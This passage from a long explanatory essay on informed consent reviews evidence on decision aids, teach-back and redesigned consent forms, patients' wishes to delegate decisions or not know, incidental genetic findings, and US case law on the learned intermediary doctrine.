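Usual care was often a weak comparison, since it could mean general information, a leaflet about something else or nothing at all. Part of the gain in knowledge may therefore come from giving patients any relevant information, rather than from the special features of an aid. The match between patients' choices and values is the most important result, because knowledge matters mainly as a means to it, but only about a tenth of the trials contributed to that estimate. The aids had no effect on regret, which probably depends a good deal on how the treatment turns out.

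Decision aids are still uncommon in ordinary care, probably more because of the work needed outside the appointment than because of the time they add to it. In trials, aids that patients used before the appointment did not lengthen it, though only five small trials measured this, and aids used during the appointment added a minute and a half. Each aid covers one decision, and somebody has to write it, revise it when the evidence changes, and get it to the patient in time. The law gives doctors little extra reason to do this work, because a careful spoken explanation already meets the legal requirement.

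### Teach-back

Teach-back is cheaper because it needs no materials. The doctor explains one point and asks the patient to repeat it in their own words. If anything is missing or wrong, the doctor explains that part differently and asks again.

Suppose a surgeon is proposing the operation that Jerry Canterbury had. She says it should relieve the pressure on the nerve, but that it leaves about one patient in a hundred paralysed. Then she says, "I want to check that I explained that properly. What will you tell your wife about the risks?" The patient answers that it's a routine operation and he will be sore for a few weeks. He has left out the paralysis, so she tries again, saying, "If I did this operation on a hundred people, about one of them might not walk again." This time he says, "So there's a small chance I end up in a wheelchair." She can now ask whether he wants to go ahead.

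Her question presents the exercise as a test of her explanation, so he need not feel embarrassed. It also concerns his own operation, which matters because a patient can repeat a definition without applying it. The young woman in the psychiatric drug trial, for example, could define randomisation but did not apply it to her own treatment.

The evidence for teach-back is promising but thin. Glaser, Nouri and colleagues (2020), in *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent*, reviewed 52 studies, published between 2008 and 2018, of 60 attempts to improve consent to medical and surgical procedures. Interactive methods appeared to work best, particularly those that tested patients and corrected their mistakes. But some of the studies did not assign patients at random, and *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*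 found few studies of teach-back in surgery. The same paper cites a 2021 survey in which only 17 per cent of hospital doctors in training routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans back to them, though doing so requires no special materials.

### Which changes help trial participants?

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed randomised tests of 54 ways to improve consent, nearly all of them for medical research, and found that no approach worked reliably.

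| Approach | Number tested | Number that significantly improved understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned consent form | 22 | 9 |
| Video, audio or computer presentation | 16 | 5 |
| Longer discussion | 6 | 3 |
| Quiz with feedback | 3 | 1 |
| Other | 7 | 2 |

Because the studies used different tests, Nishimura and colleagues converted the results that they could pool to a common scale, the standardised mean difference:

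*d* = (average score with the new method − average score with the old one) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The pooled *d* for redesigned forms was 1.73. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average reader of a new form above about 96 per cent of the people who read the old one. The improvement looks much smaller in the raw scores. The pooled figure covers only 11 of the 22 redesigned forms. The review lists percentage scores for 21 of the 22, and their median gain is 3 points out of 100.

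Much of the apparent benefit also came from artificial settings. In simulated studies, where people only imagined joining a trial, *d* was 2.23. In real ones it was 0.57, which could be due to chance. Similarly, *d* was 2.60 in studies that left people alone with the form, but 0.33 in those where a member of the research team was present. A probable reason is that staff answer questions and explain what a bad form leaves unclear, so the wording matters less.

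Conversation can help. Patients considering real cancer trials scored an average of 83 per cent after a phone call from an oncology nurse, compared with 66 per cent for patients who had no call. Group discussions with parents in Vellore, India, made no difference. Nishimura and colleagues give two pooled values of *d* for longer discussions, 0.53 in the abstract and 1.03 in the results, both significantly above zero.

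The largest gain from a quiz came in a study of elderly volunteers. Those who retook the quiz up to three times if they made mistakes scored 89 per cent, while those who took it once scored 69 per cent. Some of that gain may come from practice on the same questions.

Videos and computer presentations had no reliable effect on average, partly because the category is so broad. One "multimedia" intervention was the standard consent form on a screen. The format of a fact can matter more than the medium. In an online study of several thousand parents, small pictures showing how many people a treatment would help or harm raised understanding from 49 to 67 per cent, while tables of the same kind of information did not raise it.

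Giving patients a form earlier can also improve their understanding. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice*, a review of consent forms written for a single operation, found five studies in which patients understood more with the specific form. None of the five was at low risk of bias. In one, the comparison group saw only a generic form on the day of surgery, while the other group had received the specific form by post two weeks earlier. The group with the specific form knew more about the risks and alternatives, but they had also had two weeks to read about them.

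### Three forms for one trial

A recent experiment better isolates the effect of the written form. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) took a 21-page form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a trial of a stroke-prevention drug and wrote two shorter versions. They randomly assigned 334 American adults to read one of the three forms and imagine they were patients deciding whether to join the trial.

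The medium version dropped repetition and used short, active sentences and everyday words, such as "getting paid back" instead of "reimbursed". It put the risks in tables and showed the clinic visits on a timeline. The short version followed a summary template that the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in 2024. Participants read the form online, with a timer on each page and no way to go back, and then answered 14 questions from memory.

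| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Thought the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |

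Readers of the medium form answered about two more questions correctly than readers of the long one. The difference between the short and long forms could have been due to chance. The medium and short forms were about equally easy to read, so plain language alone does not explain why the medium one did better. Its room for explanation probably also helped. Some questions concerned practical details, such as the tests in the trial and how long it would last, and a three-page form has little room for these. More readers of the short form wanted further information about the study's procedures.

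Very few participants noticed how much they had missed. Of all participants, 95.2 per cent felt well or very well informed, and the proportion barely varied between the forms. Among readers of the long form, 93 per cent felt this way, but fewer than a third could name the drug's most common risk. A hospital would therefore not have discovered the problems with the worst of the three forms by asking people whether they felt informed.

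The participants were healthy volunteers with no real decision to make, and they did not talk with research staff. Emanuel and colleagues accept that such a conversation might remove all the differences between the forms, and Nishimura's results for studies with staff present suggest that it would at least shrink them. The timers, however, may have helped the long version, which might do even worse outside an experiment, where people can skip most of its 21 pages. The experiment also covered only one trial, and a complicated cancer study would be harder to describe in 14 pages.

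Emanuel and colleagues report that the medium form's gain in comprehension did not extend to less educated and minority participants, though the form did not reduce their comprehension either. This is disappointing because the form was written for people who read at the level of an eleven- or twelve-year-old.

Other tests of simpler forms have had mixed results. *Supporting informed clinical trial decisions*, a paper about a digital aid for people with intellectual disabilities, cites three studies that compared simplified forms with standard ones. In two, people who read the simplified form understood no less, and in the third they understood more. Even when a simplified form doesn't improve understanding, it saves readers time.

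There is little sign that clear explanation drives volunteers away. In Nishimura's review, only one of the methods tested in real trials reduced enrolment. In the 2026 experiment, 29 per cent of people who read the long form said they were likely to join, compared with 19 per cent for each of the other forms, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Consent forms stay long mainly because of the institutions that produce them. Sponsors and hospitals worry about lawsuits. Research ethics committees, which must approve a study before it can recruit anyone, often require their own standard passages, which averaged 463 words at an eleventh-grade reading level in earlier studies. Emanuel and colleagues argue that a form people don't understand offers poor protection against legal claims. Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have added parts of the medium design to their templates.

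### The key information rule

American regulators have tried to fix the problem by changing the order of the consent form. In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised the Common Rule, the federal regulation that protects people in research. It now requires consent to begin with a "concise and focused presentation of the key information" most likely to help someone see why they might or might not want to take part. The rest of the form must also help them understand those reasons rather than merely list isolated facts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has its own rules for drug and device trials, proposed the same requirement in 2022.

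In March 2024, the two agencies explained how researchers might comply. Their joint draft, FDA's *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent* (2024), recommends an opening section of no more than a few pages, which need not cover every topic required in the full form. HHS's *Draft Guidance*, the version amended in February 2025, suggests putting each topic in its own box and the most serious and common risks on the first page if possible. It also suggests that researchers consider describing the care a patient would receive outside the study, and then how the study would differ. That could help with the therapeutic misconception, much as the slideshow in the reframing trial did.

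The guidance is not yet final. FDA's *OCMO Guidance Agenda*, the 2026 work plan of its chief medical officer's office, lists it among documents still to come but not among that year's priorities. The Common Rule's key information requirement is already binding, but the guidance on how to meet it would not be binding even if finalized.

The rule's weakness is that people may read only the opening summary. Emanuel and colleagues cite earlier research in which participants who received a short summary with a standard form routinely ignored the full form. Such readers would know about as much as people who got the three-page form, who did no better than readers of the original 21 pages. A summary works best if it leads into a readable document or a conversation, and adding one to an unchanged form may achieve little.

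### Understanding the choice and checking it

The best-supported gains are worthwhile but leave many people with serious gaps in understanding. Decision aids raise patients' knowledge by about 12 points out of 100, and the medium consent form raised its readers' scores by about 14. But about a quarter of that form's readers did not understand randomisation, and nearly a third could not name the most common risk. Conversation might improve understanding further, especially if the doctor checks what the patient has understood, but few hospitals could tell from their records whether that had happened.

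Even a perfect score on a comprehension test would not show that the doctor had offered the right options. Suppose Nadine Montgomery's obstetrician had given her a clear leaflet about vaginal birth and used teach-back on every page, but had left out the risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. Montgomery could have answered every question correctly without learning the fact that might have led her to ask for a caesarean. Researchers usually base the correct answers on the information participants received, so the test cannot detect what that information left out.

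Decision aids reduce this problem because they must set out the alternatives, and a patient can compare an aid written elsewhere with what her own doctor recommends. But she usually cannot tell whether its list of options is complete or its figures are right. To check, she would need medical knowledge or another expert with no stake in the recommendation. She may not think to ask for one, since nearly everyone in the 2026 experiment felt well informed, including most of those who had missed the main risk.

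## What if people would rather not decide, or not know?

Better explanations help people who want to hear them and then decide, but not everyone wants both. A woman with breast cancer may want to hear about every treatment and then have her surgeon choose. A man may agree to an operation but ask the surgeon not to tell him the details. Someone whose father has Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, may not want to learn whether she carries the gene.

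Patients who want information do not necessarily want to decide. *Teaching Shared Decision Making to Undergraduate Medical Students* cites a 1998 literature review in which more than 92 per cent of patients wanted to know about their illness. About half of them wanted to leave the decision to their doctor once informed. Only 3 to 8 per cent wanted a passive role and no information.

### Leaving the decision to the doctor

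Researchers usually measure how much say patients want with the Control Preferences Scale. As *Predicting the preferences for involvement in medical decision making* describes it, patients sort five cards, each with a cartoon and a statement, from the role they like most to the one they like least:

- A: I decide on my own.
- B: I decide after considering my doctor's opinion.
- C: My doctor and I decide together.
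- D: My doctor decides after seriously considering my opinion.
- E: My doctor decides.

In the original version, patients compare the cards two at a time until all five are in order. Many researchers use only each patient's first choice, and count A and B as active, C as shared, and D and E as passive. The "passive" group therefore includes people who want the doctor to take their opinion seriously. The cards also don't measure how much patients want to be told.

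In *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, Brom, Hopmans and colleagues (2014) reviewed 44 studies of 52 groups of patients. Most of the studies used this scale. The share who wanted a passive role ranged from 4 per cent in a small group of American women with breast cancer to 80 per cent in a group of British patients with bowel cancer. The answers varied with the patients' illness, what researchers asked, and when they asked it.

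| Groups of patients | Groups in which a passive role was the commonest choice |
|---|---|
| Asked about medical decisions in general | 12 of 29 |
| Asked about a specific treatment | 2 of 22 |
| Asked before the decision | 2 of 15 |
| Asked after the decision | 12 of 37 |
| With cancer | 14 of 43 |
| With other conditions | 0 of 6 |

Different groups answered the general and specific questions, so the wording may not explain the whole gap between their answers. Many of the specific questions concerned breast cancer surgery, where a woman's feelings about her own body matter a great deal. People asked afterwards may also adjust their stated preference to fit what happened.

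Patients may want to hand over one part of a decision and keep another. *What Role Do Patients Wish to Play in Treatment Decision Making?* (Kraetschmer, Irvine and Deber, 1996) separated finding the right medical answer from choosing between outcomes. In Nadine Montgomery's case, an obstetrician could best estimate the chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, but whether to accept that risk or have a caesarean depended on what Montgomery cared about. The study surveyed 300 Toronto patients who were having an X-ray of their arteries, using a scale from 1 (doctor only) to 5 (patient only). On the medical questions, 98 per cent of scores fell between 1 and 3, while 78 per cent of scores on choosing outcomes fell between 3 and 5. These figures overstate the contrast, because a patient who wanted to share everything equally would score 3 throughout and count towards both. Patients were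 more willing to hand over control when the imagined illness might kill them.

In 2002, the General Social Survey asked a national sample of Americans how far they agreed that they would rather let their doctor make their medical decisions (the *docdecid* question). About 52 per cent of 2,765 respondents preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor, but 96 per cent wanted the doctor to offer them choices and ask their opinion. Most of those who would leave the decision to the doctor therefore still wanted to hear the options and be consulted.

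Arora and McHorney (2000), in *Patient Preferences for Medical Decision Making*, put the same statement to Americans who had chronic illnesses such as diabetes, heart disease and depression. They report that 69 per cent preferred to leave decisions to the doctor, or about 62 per cent if the 11 per cent who were uncertain are included in the total. Younger and better educated patients were more likely to want an active role. For patients aged 35 to 44, the odds of wanting one were 6.85 times the odds for patients aged 75 or over. If 15 in 100 of the oldest group wanted an active role, that ratio would mean about 55 in 100 of those aged 35 to 44 did.

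The age gap may be closing. *A meta-analysis on the role older adults with cancer favour* (2023) combined 33 studies of 17,197 adults with cancer. It found that patients had come to want a more active role over the previous decade, with no difference between those above and below 65. Arora and McHorney's data came from the late 1980s, so their results may partly reflect the period in which their oldest patients grew up. Patients can also seem passive because they feel they have no choice. *Treatment decision-making and quality of life versus length of life preferences*, a review of older people with early cancer, describes a study in which 78 per cent of patients felt this way about their treatment.

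Healthy people may not foresee how illness will change what they want. *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded* cites a survey in which 2,383 American adults who had never had cancer imagined being diagnosed with it. Only 8 per cent wanted a passive role. Across the 31 studies of people with cancer in *Patients' preferred and perceived level of involvement*, the median share who wanted a passive role was 27 per cent.

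### Why patients may not want the job

Carl Schneider had studied reluctant decision-makers before he and Ben-Shahar attacked mandated disclosure. In *The Life of the Sick Person*, an extract from his book *The Practice of Autonomy*, Schneider (1998) argues that bioethicists have misjudged what it is like to be ill. Illness can take away the energy and concentration that medical decisions require, yet bioethicists reason that patients must want to make these decisions because they are important and people want to control the important decisions in their lives.

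His evidence comes largely from patients' memoirs. One man with cancer could not read a newspaper for more than 15 minutes. The choreographer Agnes de Mille, who had a stroke, found that every small action had become a test of skill, and she resisted even her doctors' attempts to explain her condition. Other patients feared they would blame themselves if they chose badly, and some found medicine boring.

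Several of Schneider's reluctant patients were doctors. Plainer language would not have helped one with cancer, who could easily have read his own chest X-rays on the way back to the clinic but never looked because he was terrified of finding more disease.

Memoirs can't show how common these feelings are, but they explain why someone might sensibly refuse a decision that the law reserves for them. Schneider (2006), in *After Autonomy*, objects to what he calls "mandatory autonomy", the view that patients have a duty to decide for themselves. The surveys support his case against forcing every patient to choose, but they don't justify doctors in assuming that a quiet patient wants to delegate. In Brom's review, an average of 60 per cent of patients had the role they wanted, and in most groups those who didn't more often wanted a larger say than a smaller one.

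Doctors could ask patients what they prefer, but they seldom do. Schneider cites a study of consultations in which doctors discussed the patient's role in only 5 to 18 per cent of decisions, depending on how complex the decision was.

### Giving up the right to hear the details

A patient who asks not to hear the details waives the right to be told them. (A research ethics committee may also "waive" consent, but then the committee makes the decision instead of the participant.) In Montgomery's case, the UK Supreme Court accepted that doctors need not discuss risks with a patient who makes clear that she would rather not.

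A patient who hands over a decision this way may skip the list of complications, but she still has to know what she is letting the surgeon do. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* (Davies and Parker, 2022) quotes guidance on this from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. Under that guidance, if a patient asks the doctor to decide, the doctor should explain that it is still important to understand the options and what the treatment will involve.

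A waiver is valid only if the patient is competent, under no pressure, and aware of what she is giving up. She needs to know that the doctor has something to tell her, that she is entitled to hear it, and that she can refuse the treatment. If she says "whatever you think, doctor" because she believes the doctor decides anyway, her words are not a valid waiver.

Someone who declines information can't know exactly what she is giving up without hearing it, but she can know what kind of information it is. Millum and Bromwich's imaginary participant could validly accept dangers that nobody was able to describe, because he knew that there might be some. Suppose Jerry Canterbury had told his surgeon, Spence, that he didn't want to hear about the risks, expecting only a few weeks of soreness. Spence could have replied that some of the risks were serious and permanent, and asked whether he still preferred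 not to hear them. If Canterbury had said yes, he would have knowingly accepted a serious risk without having to picture himself paralysed.

Therapeutic privilege is a doctor's power to withhold information because hearing it would harm the patient. Unlike a waiver, which the patient chooses and can take back, the privilege leaves the choice to the doctor, and the patient may never discover that there was anything to ask about. Courts therefore keep it narrow. As in Canterbury's case, a doctor's fear that the patient will refuse treatment does not justify silence, because the right to decide would mean little if doctors could withhold any fact that might lead to a refusal. A doctor who suspects that a frightened patient would rather not know can usually ask her how much she wants to hear instead of relying on the privilege.

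### The right not to know

Some people would rather not know something about their health, even when they have no treatment to choose. Article 10 of the Oviedo Convention, a treaty on medicine and human rights that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1997, entitles people to any information collected about their health. It also requires others to respect the wishes of those who do not want that information. In exceptional cases, national laws may restrict both rights in the patient's interests.

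The bioethicist Roberto Andorno defended the right not to know in 2004 as a form of autonomy. *The Right to Know* explains his argument that a researcher who tells people something they did not want to hear has made a decision that belonged to them. Unwanted disclosure is also irreversible, while a person who has not been told can still ask later. Andorno did not think the right was absolute. A person must explicitly choose not to know, and the right may give way when others would otherwise be seriously harmed.

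John Harris and Kirsty Keywood argued in 2001 that autonomy cannot support a right to ignorance, because people who lack facts relevant to their choices are less able to govern their own lives. Rosamond Rhodes goes further and argues that people have a duty to inform themselves, partly because their genes also concern their relatives.

The objection from autonomy is strong when a fact would change what someone does, such as a treatable cancer risk. It is weaker for a woman who knows she has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the Huntington's gene and decides to live with the uncertainty. She still has a fairly accurate picture of her situation, and can make a will, save money and think about whether to have children. In *The Right Not to Know*, Davies and Savulescu (2020) argue that treating autonomy as freedom to do what one wants does not justify an unlimited right to ignorance, and that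 treating it as a duty of self-government does not rule out the right altogether.

Relatives make it harder to respect a person's wish not to know. *The relative importance of undesirable truths* describes a hypothetical case in which Francis and his son George may both have inherited the Huntington's gene. George wants a test, and Francis would rather not know. If George has the gene, so does Francis, and George would find it difficult to hide the result.

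Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, argues that a patient may have a moral obligation to learn something because his ignorance would burden others, and still have a right not to have medical professionals force it on him. On this view, the clinic should not telephone Francis with the result, but his right against the clinic does not let him stop George from taking the test. The view also leaves open what George owes his father once he knows.

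### The dispute over incidental findings

Genetic sequencing made this philosophical argument practical. A laboratory that reads much of a patient's DNA to explain one illness can also discover a risk of another. In March 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), a professional body, recommended that laboratories report harmful variants in 56 genes linked to 24 conditions that doctors could do something about. According to *The best interests of the child and the return of results*, laboratories were to report these variants whatever the patient's age or wishes. A patient who wanted an illness explained but did not want to learn about a cancer risk would have had to refuse sequencing.

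The ACMG's justification drew on relatives' interests. Suppose a laboratory sequences a child's DNA to explain a developmental disorder and finds a harmful variant in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer. The child cannot benefit for many years, but her mother may carry the same variant and could have extra screening or preventive surgery now. If the family declined to hear the result, the mother might learn of her risk only when she developed cancer.

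Critics appealed to the patient's right to choose, but they also doubted that the information was reliable. *Identification of Medically Actionable Secondary Findings in the 1000 Genomes* reports their concern that nobody knew how well the variants predicted disease in the general population. A variant that often causes illness in families with a long history of it may be much less dangerous in someone without that history, and reporting it could cause needless anxiety and surgery. This uncertainty weakens the case for overriding a refusal, because the duty to know is most convincing when the information is reliable and the person can act on it.

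In 2014 the ACMG revised its recommendation to let patients opt out. Doctors need to offer that choice before the test, because asking afterward whether a patient wants to hear about a serious finding reveals that there is one. *Criteria for reporting incidental findings in clinical exome sequencing*, a Belgian study, found that American, European and Canadian policies still differed on whether patients could opt out.

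### When may someone else decide?

Davies and Parker propose a formal way for patients to hand over a decision. A competent patient could appoint the doctor as a fiduciary, someone who must act in another person's interests. The patient would remain in charge unless they chose to transfer authority over a particular medical decision, and they could take it back at any time. The doctor would have to find out what the patient values and choose what was best for that patient.

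These conditions distinguish delegation from the older practice in which doctors simply decided. A patient who knows the choice is hers and gives it to her doctor has authorised the doctor in Faden and Beauchamp's full sense.

The proposal would change British practice, because under the General Medical Council's guidance nobody else can decide for an adult with capacity. Davies and Parker think the current informal approach causes mistakes. If a doctor recommends one of two treatments and the patient says "You choose", she may be accepting the recommendation or handing over the decision, and doctor and patient may leave with different ideas about who is responsible.

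A hurried or prejudiced doctor could misuse a formal procedure by pressing a vulnerable patient to sign her authority away. Davies and Parker suggest that a senior colleague, an ethics board or a friend of the patient could check the transfer, and that doctors could be required to record the reasons for their decisions. Without an outside check, a signed transfer could become another form that protects the doctor more than the patient.

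They leave open how much a patient must hear after delegating. She surely needs to hear something, because a right to take back control is of little use if she doesn't know that her treatment is failing or that the doctor now plans a riskier one. Many patients seem to want to delegate this way, staying informed and able to take back control. In *Examining chronic care patient preferences for involvement in health‐care decision making*, people with Parkinson's disease who preferred to delegate still expected to hear the options and to consent to the doctor's final choice. *Shared decision making in surgery* describes breast cancer patients who wanted guidance because they did not trust their own judgement. They felt that the decision was partly theirs because they could discuss the surgeon's recommendation and refuse it.

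The loyalty requirement limits who can decide for someone else. A financial adviser who earns commission must be bound by further duties before a client can safely say "you decide". A trial investigator is a worse choice because she has to follow the study's design. A participant with the therapeutic misconception may believe that he has left the choice of treatment to his doctor when it is assigned at random.

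## When does the law send the warning to an expert instead of the user?

Under American law, the maker of a prescription drug usually has to warn only the doctor, whereas the maker of a ladder must warn the person who will climb it. Lawyers call the drug rule the learned intermediary doctrine, because the doctor is an expert who receives the warning in the patient's place. A patient who tells the doctor "you decide" has chosen to rely on an expert, and the doctrine makes part of that choice in advance.

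Suppose a manufacturer discovers that its arthritis drug destroys part of the retina in a few long-term users. It warns doctors of the danger and its early signs. One doctor has a patient whose arthritis has resisted every other treatment, but who already sees badly with one eye. The doctor weighs these two facts, which the manufacturer could not know. She tells the patient about the risk, recommends the drug anyway, and arranges an eye test every few months. The manufacturer met its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor. If she had not told the patient about the risk, the patient could have sued her but not the manufacturer, as Justice Groban of the California Supreme Court explained in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024).

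### How the doctrine developed

*The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2014), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, traces the idea to *Marcus v. Specific Pharmaceuticals*, a 1948 ruling by a New York trial court. The judge did not require the maker of a prescription medicine to warn patients, who could get it only through a doctor.

The name comes from the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967), a federal appeal that the manufacturer lost. Maxine Cornish took Aralen, a form of chloroquine prescribed for arthritis, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her sight. The first medical article on this side effect appeared in October 1959, almost a year after she started. In 1960 Sterling listed the danger on the product cards that its sales representatives gave to doctors, but the jury could have concluded from the testimony that doctors did not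 regularly look at these cards. Sterling did not write to all doctors about the danger until January 1963, the month after Cornish stopped taking the drug.

Sterling argued that it owed no warning about a reaction that affected only a few unusually sensitive people. Some courts had accepted this argument for ordinary goods, because a label telling allergic people to avoid a cosmetic helps only those who already know about their allergy. The judges saw the doctor's involvement as a reason to require a warning, because a doctor who knows the symptoms can watch for them and has an excellent chance of preventing the injury, especially when it develops slowly. They also refused to let Sterling blame Cornish's doctors for failing to keep up with the medical literature, since the only issue was whether the company had made reasonable efforts to warn the doctors.

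In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, included the doctrine in section 6(d) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Courts are not bound by a Restatement but often follow it. Under section 6(d), a manufacturer must give reasonable warnings to the doctors and other health workers who are in a position to reduce the risk. It must warn patients directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that nobody treating them will be in that position.

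Reed Smith (1998), a law firm that defends manufacturers, gives two further reasons for not requiring direct warnings. A frightened patient might refuse a drug that would save his life, and manufacturers have no sure way to reach patients. The second reason is much weaker now that American drug companies advertise on television.

### When the doctor's role breaks down

The doctrine makes sense if the doctor understands the warning, knows the patient, is independent of the seller, owes the patient a duty, and actually decides whether the patient gets the product. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, described the doctor's choice as a judgement "bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". Courts still quote that sentence, but no doctor had made such a judgement in *Reyes*. A nurse at a Texas public clinic had given polio vaccine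 to an eight-month-old girl, who then developed polio. The court held that the manufacturer should have made sure her parents received a warning.

Judge Merrill (1968) had reached the same result for an adult in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories*. Glynn Davis caught polio after taking the vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. At his age, the risk of catching polio from the vaccine was about one in a million, roughly the same as the risk without it. A sensible person could have chosen either way, and nobody at the clinic was weighing the choice for each patient. Congress changed the law for most childhood vaccines in 1986. Their makers are not liable merely for failing to warn patients directly, and clinics must hand out standard information sheets instead.

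A doctor prescribes oral contraceptives, but the patient does more of the deciding. Carole MacDonald had a stroke after taking the pill for about three years. The pill's leaflet mentioned blood clots in the brain but did not use the word "stroke". In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1985), the highest court of Massachusetts held that the manufacturer had to warn her directly. The judges observed that healthy women often choose the pill themselves and may see the prescribing doctor only once a year, which leaves little chance to ask questions. Federal rules already required manufacturers to give these women written information, so direct warnings were possible.

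An exception for drugs advertised to patients has been more divisive. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's highest court heard a case about Norplant, a contraceptive implant that its maker had advertised to women on television and in magazines. The court held that a company that markets a drug directly to patients cannot rely on doctors alone to warn them. But it would presume that the company had met its duty to warn if it followed federal rules on drug advertising.

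Other states have not followed. Crowell's *Texas Supreme Court Recognizes "Learned Intermediary" Prescription Drug Defense* reports that Texas's highest court overturned an exception created by lower courts. Washington's highest court declined to create one in the case of a man who reportedly had a stroke after taking Cialis, a heavily advertised erectile dysfunction drug. According to Insurance Journal (2022), the judges thought that the reasons for the doctrine still applied when drugs were advertised, and that state law already adequately regulated drug warnings and advertising. A lawyer quoted by MedCity News said that New Jersey was still the only state with such an exception.

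Washington's judges had a point, because a patient who has seen an advertisement still needs a prescription. But an advertisement can settle a patient's opinion of a drug before the doctor mentions any risk. About one American adult in eight has used the new weight-loss drugs, and Farpour argues in *Informed or Influenced?* that the heavy advertising of these drugs may justify another exception.

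West Virginia's highest court went furthest, rejecting the whole doctrine in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corp. v. Karl* (2007). The case concerned a woman who died suddenly, days after starting the heartburn drug Propulsid. The judges reasoned that advertising had changed how patients and doctors choose drugs, and that if manufacturers could warn patients directly in the exceptional cases, they could do so in general. The state legislature restored the doctrine by statute in 2016. Reed Smith's *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All* now lists supporting precedents in all fifty states.

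### Is a prescription necessary?

In 2026, two appeals courts disagreed about whether the doctrine covers a product that doctors choose but do not formally prescribe. In both cases, a family said that cow's milk formula for premature babies had caused necrotising enterocolitis (NEC), an often fatal inflammation of the bowel.

The first ruling came from Missouri in May. A jury had ordered Abbott Laboratories to pay $495 million, including $400 million in punitive damages, over a baby girl who developed NEC. Legal Examiner's *Missouri Appeals Court Upholds $495 Million Verdict in Abbott NEC Baby Formula* reports that the appeals court upheld the award and refused to apply the doctrine because formula is food. Abbott said in June that it would take the case to the state's supreme court, according to the news report *Missouri appeals court won't send Abbott's appeal of $495 million preterm baby*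 (2026).

Also in June, an Illinois appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in *Watson v. Mead Johnson*. Chance Dean was born more than two months premature and died of NEC after 25 days, all in intensive care. His doctors had ordered formula after considering his weight, growth, other illnesses and risk of NEC, and staff fed it to him through a tube. His mother argued that parents could buy the product online without a prescription, but the court thought this irrelevant to a baby who never left hospital. It overturned a $60 million verdict and ordered a new trial because the jury had heard that the manufacturer owed a warning to the mother as well as the doctors.

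Yeary (2026), who writes for lawyers defending drug companies, welcomes the decision because it rests on what doctors did rather than on the product's label. That is the better test if the doctrine is based on the doctor's individual judgement, since a hospital's feeding decision can involve far more medical judgement than a routine repeat prescription.

But the trial also showed that parents may be told little about the risk. Chance's mother had heard about NEC from the doctors, but she didn't learn that her son was getting formula until she saw a bottle of it in the unit. One of the manufacturer's expert witnesses, a specialist in newborn care, admitted that he did not tell parents formula may carry NEC risks that human milk does not. He also testified that the evidence did not show that formula causes the disease, so he may have thought there was nothing to warn about. Whatever his reason,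 parents who depend on such a doctor would not hear about the possible risk from him or, under the Illinois ruling, from the manufacturer.

### What if the doctor would have prescribed it anyway?

A patient who proves that the manufacturer failed to warn her doctor must still prove that a proper warning would have prevented her injury. After at least nine drugs had failed to help Michelle Himes with her severe depression, her doctor gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times, using a machine made by Somatics. She says the treatment caused permanent brain damage and memory loss, and that she had heard only about short-term memory loss. The doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even if he had known of the permanent risks. A federal district court ruled for Somatics, reasoning that a stronger warning would have changed nothing.

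When the case reached the California Supreme Court, Groban and his colleagues rejected that reasoning. They held that a patient can still win by proving two things:

- Her doctor would have passed the stronger warning on to her.
- An objectively prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment, even though the doctor still recommended it.

Groban argued that informed consent would be unnecessary if only the doctor's decision counted. The doctor gives advice, but the patient may reject it. The court would not simply accept a patient's word that she would have refused, because anyone suffering from a side effect is likely to believe this in hindsight. The D.C. Circuit had made the same argument when it adopted a prudent-person test in Canterbury's case.

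The test takes account of the patient's own circumstances. Groban cites a paralysed man who depended on his arms and shoulders to move about and was already improving with physiotherapy. A jury could find that a prudent person in his position would have refused to let a doctor manipulate his shoulder under anaesthetic if he had known that it might tear a tendon and break a bone. Someone with severe depression and few remaining options will usually find it harder to show that a prudent person in their position would have refused treatment. Groban accepts that prudent patients would rarely refuse what their doctor considers a last resort to save their lives.

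On remand in October 2024, the district court refused to end Himes's case without a trial. Her doctor had said he would put any such warning from Somatics in his consent form, and she had evidence that she could have tried individual therapy first. Drug and Device Law Blog's *California District Court Punts on Learned Intermediary Causation Post-Himes* (2024) objects that nobody had offered her this therapy, so a person in her position would not have considered it. That objection is weak, because Groban had listed the availability of other treatments, and how far the patient had tried them, among the facts to consider. The blog makes a better point about her evidence disputing the treatment's long-term safety. Nothing in the ruling showed that her doctor would have told her about that evidence, and she could have acted only on what she was told.

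A jury may still find against her. In Jeffrey Thelen's earlier case against Somatics, the jury found that the company had failed to warn about the risks but that this failure had not caused his injuries, according to his lawyers at Wisner Baum.

### Do doctors read warnings and pass them on?

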